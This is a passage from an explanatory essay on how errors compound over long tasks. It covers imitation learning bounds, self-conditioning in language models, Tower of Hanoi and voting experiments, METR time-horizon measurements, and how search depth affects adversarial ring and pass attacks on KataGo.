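Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations, and its theory makes the role of recovery precise. Suppose the agent picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. A wrong action may take it somewhere the expert never went, where the demonstrations are no help and its error rate could be much higher. For example, a program that learned to drive from a careful driver may never have seen how to get back onto the road.

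Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). If each of T steps can cost at most 1, they proved that the agent's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

T²ε

The number of steps lost to mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length, because a longer task gives the agent more chances to make a mistake and leaves more steps for each mistake to spoil. If an agent has a 1/10,000 chance of leaving the road at each step and never gets back, it spends about 48 steps off the road on average in a task of 1,000 steps. In a task of 2,000 steps, it spends about 187 off the road, nearly four times as many.

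Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The agent acts for itself, the expert labels the situations it gets into with the right actions, and the agent trains on these labels along with the original demonstrations. It therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes. Apart from smaller terms, its extra cost is at most

uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the agent itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could always recover with a loss of five steps, u is 5 and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake can lose everything that remains, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. So DAgger's guarantee has no advantage in tasks that allow no mistakes, because even an expert can't repair the damage.

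These bounds treat ε as a fixed number, but the error rate may fall as the task gets longer, since a longer demonstration contains more examples. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra used this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They studied plain copying, with a training method that penalizes the agent according to the logarithm of the probability it gave the expert's action. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the agent's shortfall after n demonstrations is, up to constants, at most

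R × log|Π| / n

R is the largest total reward an episode can give, and |Π| is the number of policies the agent can choose from. The number of steps doesn't appear. With n demonstrations of T steps each, the agent sees nT examples, so its error rate per step can fall in proportion to 1/(nT). Multiplying that by T steps gives a total proportional to 1/n, however long the task is.

The result covers tasks where a single mistake loses everything, because it bounds the chance of departing from the expert at any point in the episode. But it assumes that one of the available policies matches the expert exactly and that the number of policies doesn't grow with the length of the task. An agent that needs a separate rule for every step, as on the combination lock, has more to learn on a longer task. Foster, Block and Misra also assume that there is an expert to copy, so their result doesn't help an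 agent that must find the winning strategy itself.

### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

For language models, the assumption of independent errors can fail in a harmful way. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from -99 to 99. On each turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong total means the model made a mistake in carrying out a plan it already had.

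All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total right for 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed constant, it would have been at most 95.5% per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately and found that accuracy fell as the task went on.

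To test whether the growing length of the conversation caused this, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since another error is a likely continuation of a text full of errors. They report the same effect in agents working on ALFWorld and WebShop, the household and shopping tasks mentioned earlier.

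For a model like this, a formula based on its initial accuracy overestimates its success on long tasks. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. For models that didn't reason first, deleting the history helped, but asking them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem.

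Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues asked 2025 models for the sum of a long list in one turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with an accuracy of at least 80%, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one fatal error in 9,750 steps. A long sum is easier than most long tasks because a model can add up parts of it separately. The experiments also count an attempt as failed after its first error, so they don't measure how well the models recover.

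### The Tower of Hanoi

Compounding errors can easily look like a failure to reason, as a dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. A simple procedure gives every move, so adding disks makes the solution longer but doesn't require any new idea.

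Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to zero beyond a certain size. Giving them the procedure in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning had a basic limit.

Compounding errors alone would produce a similar collapse. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right but can't recover from mistakes solves the eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time, ten disks 36% and twelve disks less than 2%. The drop looks sudden because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, so they seem to have known what to do but failed to keep doing it correctly.

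A constant error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles grew past a certain size, even though they had room for more.

Alex Lawsen raised different objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The largest Hanoi puzzles required longer answers than the models could write, and some of the River Crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. In Lawsen's preliminary tests, models did well on 15 disks when they could write a program that prints the moves. That shows they knew the procedure, but writing a few lines of code is a much shorter task than listing 32,767 moves.

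The limit on answer length can't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. At ten tokens per move, a ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had models give only a few moves at a time, but they still struggled at around eight disks. The same models easily solved very large River Crossing puzzles once the unsolvable ones were removed. So a puzzle's size is a poor guide to its difficulty for these models.

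### Voting on every move

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their system calls the model separately for every move. Each call includes the current position, the previous move and the general strategy, but not the rest of the history, which prevents self-conditioning. For each move, the system samples answers until one leads every other by k votes.

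Suppose each call gives the right move with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right move then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The table shows what this does for a model that is right 99% of the time, if its errors are independent.

| Lead required | Wrong moves after voting | Chance of completing 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
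| One answer, no vote | 1 in 100 | About 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,802 | About 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong move about 99 times less likely, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves. A lead of four takes a little over four calls per move on average. A task 99 times as long would need a lead of about five.

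The real run went much as this theory predicts. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially until none remained, and the first few calls for each move made up nearly all of the cost. The run also worked with a simpler rule, in which the first answer to reach k votes wins. But a few moves took many more rounds than the rest, which suggests that errors on the same move were not fully independent. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by throwing out answers with warning signs, such as unusual length or the wrong format.

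Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. If a model usually picks the wrong move in some position, more votes make that mistake more certain. For example, a hundred copies of KataGo's network would all have rated the attacker's ring as safe. The method also needs a task that someone can split into small steps with clear right answers, and for many tasks that is as hard as rewarding each step.

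When the vote happens may also matter. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting let models handle only slightly longer sums. Their single-turn test compares totals after each attempt has accumulated its errors, while Meyerson and colleagues' system corrects an error before the next move builds on it.

### METR's time horizons

METR's results cover a much wider range of work than sums and puzzles. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, at which an agent succeeds half the time. They attribute the growth in horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, which suggests that recovering from mistakes already matters on these tasks.

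In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on its original 170 tasks and at 5 hours 20 minutes on a new set of 228. The 95% intervals ran from under 2 hours to about 21 hours on the original tasks, and from just under 3 hours to about 12 hours on the new ones. METR estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. If each model's error rate stays constant throughout a task, that growth only requires the rate to halve from one model to another every 89 days.

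The newest figures are less certain. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact number literally. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

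In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The problem remained in November, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### A test of the constant rate

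A constant error rate makes a definite prediction about more demanding standards of success. The longest task an agent completes 80% of the time should be

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.322

times as long as the longest one it completes half the time. Ord found that this roughly held for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 15 and 59 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, it gives 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27.

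Other simple models come closer. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, like a chess opponent's rating. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t), so its 80% horizon is a quarter of h.

Another alternative lets the failure rate change as the task goes on:

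S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, λ sets the overall scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant when k = 1, falls when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the constant rate after a reanalysis of METR's data found that k was below 1 for every model, usually close to 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

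| Model of failure | 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, if its 50% horizon is 289 minutes |
|---|---|
| Constant rate | 93 minutes |
| Length as a difficulty rating | 72 minutes |
| Falling rate, k = 0.6 | 44 minutes |
| METR's estimate | 27 minutes |

The choice of model matters most for high reliability. The constant rate would put the agent's 99% horizon at about 4 minutes, while a falling rate with k = 0.6 would put it at about 15 seconds. But for tasks beyond the 50% horizon, a falling rate means that success declines more slowly than Ord first thought.

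The 27 minutes could reflect differences in difficulty among METR's tasks rather than agents getting more reliable as they go along. A mix of easier and harder tasks produces the same pattern even if the failure rate is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the others. Its overall 50% horizon is about 3 hours 14 minutes. With a single constant rate, the 80% horizon would be 62 minutes, but with the mixture it is 41, because the agent fails many of the harder tasks early. On longer tasks, most of the successes come from the easier group, so the failure rate appears to fall.

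There is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every one of those tasks, six runs of a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

The way METR calculates the horizons also weakens the test. It fits one logistic curve to a model's results on all the tasks and reads both the 50% and 80% horizons off that curve, so a few failures on very short tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. A logistic curve also can't exactly match the constant-rate curve, although this alone would make little difference. A logistic curve with the same height and slope as the constant-rate curve at 50% would give an 80% horizon of 106 minutes instead of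 93.

The 27-minute estimate also predates March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters from becoming extreme. Such a penalty can also flatten a curve. The 50% horizon is uncertain too. At the low end of its interval, 110 minutes, a constant rate would put the 80% horizon at 35 minutes.

The time a task takes humans may also be a poor measure of its difficulty for AI in this range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If a model succeeds on about 80% of tasks throughout that range, a small change in its results could move its 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

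OpenAI's figures for its own research work show a similar pattern to METR's. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration* estimates that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the error rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, giving 21% for the longer tasks, so success fell less with length than a constant rate implies. But the two groups contain different tasks. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them, so a different mix of work could easily account for the difference.

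### What repeated runs can add

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the mixing problem arises whenever a logistic curve's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it is for Claude Opus 4.5. In those cases, some mixture of tasks with constant failure rates produces exactly the same curve. Tasks in which the failure rate rises can also produce it, so more results of the same kind, however precise, wouldn't show which explanation is right.

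Running each task several times could help. If an agent has a constant failure rate λ on a task of length t, the chance that two separate runs both succeed is

e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt)

which is also the chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long. This remains true when tasks have different rates, as long as the mix of rates is the same at every length. So the 50% horizon for succeeding twice should be half the ordinary one. If it is more than half, failure rates rise with length within a task, and if it is less, they fall.

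Zhao found no model for which the data clearly showed a falling rate. On METR's original tasks, the results pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models. On the newer set, they did so for three of the five models whose runs Zhao could compare across separate batches. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared for all ten leading models on that set. Zhao also cites a study by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, in which requiring four successes out of four shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 on average, compared with the factor of 4 expected if rates were constant.

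These results weaken the claim that agents become more reliable during a task, but they are weak evidence that errors build up. The rate would also seem to rise if runs tended to fail together for reasons unrelated to the task. Or tasks might get harder for an agent faster than they get longer for a human. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao notes that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding. Zhao says a proper test would give agents the same task at several lengths and run each version repeatedly. METR's data don't come from such a test.

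Even a perfect test on METR's tasks would not measure how agents perform when no mistake is allowed. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself says very few of its tasks punish mistakes. On a typical programming task, an agent can write faulty code, see it fail and fix it. An agent that completes 12-hour tasks of this kind might have a far shorter horizon on tasks where its first mistake is final.

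## Does looking ahead repair what the network misses?

Searching before it moves gives a program a chance to catch a mistake in time, and on average this makes it much stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and that searching 512 positions per move adds about 1,760 Elo points, which takes it more than 600 points above the best human. Yet KataGo loses to the ring attack even when it searches thousands of times as many positions.

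### How the search works

AlphaZero and KataGo use Monte Carlo tree search, a general method that *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) contrasts with the specially tuned searches of older chess programs. *AlphaViT* (2024), a paper on a program that plays several board games, divides it into four steps:

1. **Select.** From the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each turn until it reaches a position that isn't in its tree yet.
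2. **Expand and evaluate.** It adds the new position to the tree. The network gives each possible next move a probability, called its prior, and estimates who is winning. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result instead.
3. **Back up.** It adds this estimate to the running average of every move on the path.
4. **Play.** After repeating the first three steps a set number of times, it plays the move it has visited most.

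The score in the first step is

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average estimate after move a, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P(a) is the network's prior for that move, N is the number of visits to the position, and N(a) is the number of those visits in which the search tried move a. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The first term favours moves that have done well so far, and the second favours moves with a high prior but few visits. On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

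Suppose c is 1 and a position has had 100 visits. One move has an average of 0.60, a prior of 0.5 and 80 visits, so it scores about 0.66. Another has an average of 0.55, a prior of 0.3 and 19 visits, so it scores 0.70. The second move gets the next visit, although its average is lower.

### Neglected moves

An untried move has no average, so the program has to assume one. KataGo starts from the average for the current position and subtracts

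β × √(total prior of the moves already tried)

If β is 0.2 and the search has tried nearly all the moves the network gives a high probability, an untried move starts about 0.2 below the best one.

Suppose the only move that saves the game has a prior of 0.0001. With c = 1, the search first tries it when

0.0001 × √N > 0.2

so √N has to pass 2,000, which takes about 4 million visits. (The best move has an exploration term too, but by then it is negligible.) The required number grows with the square of the gap and shrinks with the square of the prior.

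| Prior of the neglected move | Visits before the search first tries it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 400 |
| 0.1% | 40,000 |
| 0.01% | 4 million |
| 0.001% | 400 million |

One visit may not be enough. If the network also misjudges the position after the saving move, again rating it 0.2 below the highest-rated move, the second visit comes at 16 million visits and the third at 36 million. After 100 million visits, the search has examined only five positions beyond the saving move. If the first visit reveals a win, a program that plays its most visited move still needs roughly 4 million more visits before the saving move becomes the most visited. KataGo normally avoids this delay by comparing cautious estimates of the moves' values, so a good move can be chosen with fewer visits.

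These figures depend on the settings. In *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), the exploration constant grows with the number of visits:

c = log((N + 19,653) / 19,652) + 2.5

With this constant and the same gap of 0.2, the search would try the move after about 175,000 visits instead of 4 million. *AlphaViT* adds some random choices at the current position, which gives every immediate move a chance of being searched. This doesn't help when the neglected move comes several turns later.

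### Right line, wrong judgment

The search can also examine the right moves and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the network has to evaluate the position at the end of each line unless the game is over. In the ring attack, a line reveals the danger only if it continues to the capture or nearly to it.

Even then, the average changes slowly. If a move has an average of 0.99 after 1,000 visits, 100 more visits that all end in failure lower it only to 0.90.

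The number of lines to search grows exponentially with depth. If three moves are worth considering at every turn, there are 27 lines of three moves, 6,561 of eight and about 3.5 billion of twenty. The network is supposed to reduce these numbers by picking out the important moves, but in a blind spot it may pick the wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo needs to escape the ring attack. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. The team then gave KataGo more visits in these positions and checked which move it ranked first. They repeated the test on six positions where the capture came only three moves after the decisive mistake.

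| Visits | Correct move, ten positions | Correct move, six three-move traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

In the one remaining three-move trap, KataGo still chose the wrong move with a million visits but found the right one with 2.5 million. So search does correct these mistakes, but KataGo needs far more of it than a strong player would. The positions came from an early version of the attacker, and the sample is small because the expert had to analyse each position by hand.

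The finished attacker sets deeper traps. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by the early version with 25 wins by the finished version against KataGo at 10 million visits. The average number of moves between the last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 to 8.4. None of the traps that beat the deeper search was shorter than five moves.

### Win rates as visits rise

Search easily defeats the pass attack, which tricks KataGo into passing too early. The attacker takes one corner and scatters weak stones across the rest of the board. KataGo could capture most of them, but if the game ends first, the areas containing those stones don't count for KataGo. In a sample of these games, KataGo's network predicted an average win of about 135 points after its last move, but KataGo lost by 86 points one move later.

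Search finds the mistake easily because two passes end the game, and the program then uses the actual score instead of the network's estimate. The attacker won all 160 test games against KataGo without search but only 15% against KataGo with 8 visits. It did better when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, winning 88% at 8 visits and 8% at 16. *Pass attack*, a page on the team's website, puts the limit of the attack at around 8 visits.

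Some much cruder strategies stop working just as quickly when KataGo searches. A program that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. Neither it nor the team's other hand-written strategies worked well against KataGo with four visits.

The ring attacks hold up much better, as the table shows. It combines results from Wang and colleagues and from Tseng and colleagues.

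| Attack | Program attacked | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, with exact simulation | KataGo, 2022 | 88% at 8 visits | 8% at 16 |
| Ring with many capturable stones | KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Ring after several opening passes | KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |
| Retrained ring | KataGo, May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
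| Retrained ring | KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| Ring with a small interior | KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| Larger ring | KataGo, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Original ring | KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million |

The original attacker won 82% of its games against KataGo at one million visits and 72% at 10 million, but it played only 50 games at each setting, so the drop could be chance. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel at 10 million visits, compared with 10 at one million, and more threads tend to make it weaker for a given number of visits.

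The gift attack falls in between. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits, already a superhuman setting, but Tseng and colleagues found that its win rate held up less well at high visit counts than the stronger ring attacks' did.

The number of moves before the damage appears explains much of this pattern. In the pass attack, it appears as soon as the opponent passes in reply, and in the gift attack, two or three moves later. The attack that uses a ring with many capturable stones ends when KataGo connects two parts of the ring and the attacker captures the whole group on the next move. That attack almost stopped working at 4,096 visits. In the ring attacks that still work against deep search, the capture is more moves ahead.

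But distance can't fully explain the failures, because some of the three-move traps needed hundreds of thousands of visits. In those positions, the search may have given the saving move too few visits to find even a short line, or the network may have rated the wrong move so highly that the averages changed slowly.

An attacker can beat deep search without having trained against it. The attacker that builds a ring with a small interior trained against opponents using at most 512 visits, yet it won 42% of its games against one using 65,536. Other attackers with similar training failed at high visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the starting network, the curriculum and chance all affect the result, and they found it hard to predict which attacks would still work against deeper search.

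### How much of the decline is due to better judgment?

The attacker wins less often when KataGo searches more, but this doesn't prove that KataGo evaluates rings better, since it might just build fewer of them. The attacker also predicts KataGo's moves less accurately, because it normally assumes that KataGo doesn't search.

That second problem makes the attacker lose games it should win. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at one million visits, and the team's expert found that in five of them it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. When the attacker simulated some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five, though it needed between 10 and 100,000 simulated visits. Winning those five games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%, so some of the apparent benefit of KataGo's search in the table is due to the attacker's errors.

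The tests on fixed positions avoid this difficulty because the attacker doesn't move in them. They show that KataGo's choices do improve, but slowly. To compare this with ordinary play, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly each program's results improved against a copy of itself limited to a fixed amount of search. The programs needed more search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat these copies.

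### Ladders

Ladders are an older example of a sequence of moves that Go programs fail to follow to its end. In a ladder, one player chases the other's stone diagonally across the board. At each turn, the defender has only one move that might escape and the attacker only one that continues the chase, and the same shape then repeats one step further along. If the chase reaches the edge or the attacker's stones, the defender loses the whole chain of stones, but if it reaches one of the defender's stones, the chain escapes and the attacker is usually left with a badly damaged position.

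Go beginners learn about ladders early, and a person can often read one by tracing the diagonal. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders even though it was superhuman overall. Wang and colleagues report the same problem in many programs. The problem is worst early in training and with little search, but it still occurs with thousands of visits per move.

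Search has trouble with ladders, even though they hardly branch, because they often last dozens of moves and the search sends some visits elsewhere at every turn. If each correct move keeps 90% of the visits, about one visit in 68 gets 40 moves deep; at 70%, only about one in 1.6 million does. A network that has learned the pattern can avoid the search, but whether the ladder works may depend on a single stone on the far side of the board.

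David Wu dealt with this in KataGo by using a hand-written routine to work out which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder, then giving the network the result. According to his *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the network's input also includes liberty counts, along with the stones and recent moves. When Wu removed the ladder and liberty features and some smaller Go-specific aids, KataGo learned noticeably more slowly, but together they accounted for only a small part of its overall advantage over earlier methods.

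A different network may need less help from looking ahead. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested whether a small added component could read a ladder's outcome from a network's internal activity. It used 1,655,000 ladders from recorded games, with half the ladders ending in escape and half in capture. The component did significantly better with a network that included transformer blocks than with a purely convolutional one. This shows that the information was present in the network, but not that the network could play ladders correctly.

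Hand-written features work only for weaknesses that someone already knows about. Ladders were an obvious candidate because every Go player learns them, but nobody on Wang's team knew that rings were a problem until the attacker found the weakness.

### Correct in the limit

In principle, enough search would fix all these mistakes. The exploration term for an untried move keeps growing as visits increase, so the program eventually tries every move whose prior isn't zero, at the current position and further down the tree. With unlimited search, its lines reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the result and the network's errors no longer matter. Wang and colleagues accept this argument but call that amount of search computationally impossible.

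Researchers tested whether much more search would help KataGo by taking five positions from games it had lost at one million visits. Each position was its last chance to win. They gave it one billion visits, about 100 times as much search as programs typically use in tournaments against each other, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

Even 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. At the same speed, a billion visits would take over four days per move, and a game in which KataGo made 100 moves would last more than a year. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so even a billion visits would cover almost none of them.

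Search can prove a result rather than estimate it when the problem is small enough. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* analyses 83 problems on the full-size board about whether a group of stones can survive. Specialised solvers have solved all of them completely, saving work by identifying the part of the board that affects the result. A whole game of Go is far too large to solve this way.

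The argument from the limit therefore has little bearing on any particular program. In practice, the search must reach the damage within the available time, and an attacker can choose positions where it doesn't. Wang and colleagues conclude that search is useful for making a program more robust but won't remove the weakness by itself without revolutionary progress in hardware.

### Longer reasoning in language models

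Language models can also use more computation before they answer, by writing out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues compare KataGo's search to methods that have a model simulate alternatives or reflect on its own answers.

In the running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues, reasoning kept models from making new errors because of earlier ones. But these models already know how to keep a running total, and avoiding slips is different from correcting a belief that was wrong from the start.

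For that second kind of error, the pass attack is a better guide than the ring attack to when extra thinking should help. KataGo recovered from the pass attack with a few visits because the rules determined the true result. A language model has a similar outside check when it runs a program it has written or verifies a proof with software. If it can check a step only with its own judgment, it may accept the same mistake again, as KataGo's network does each time the search uses it to evaluate a ring.
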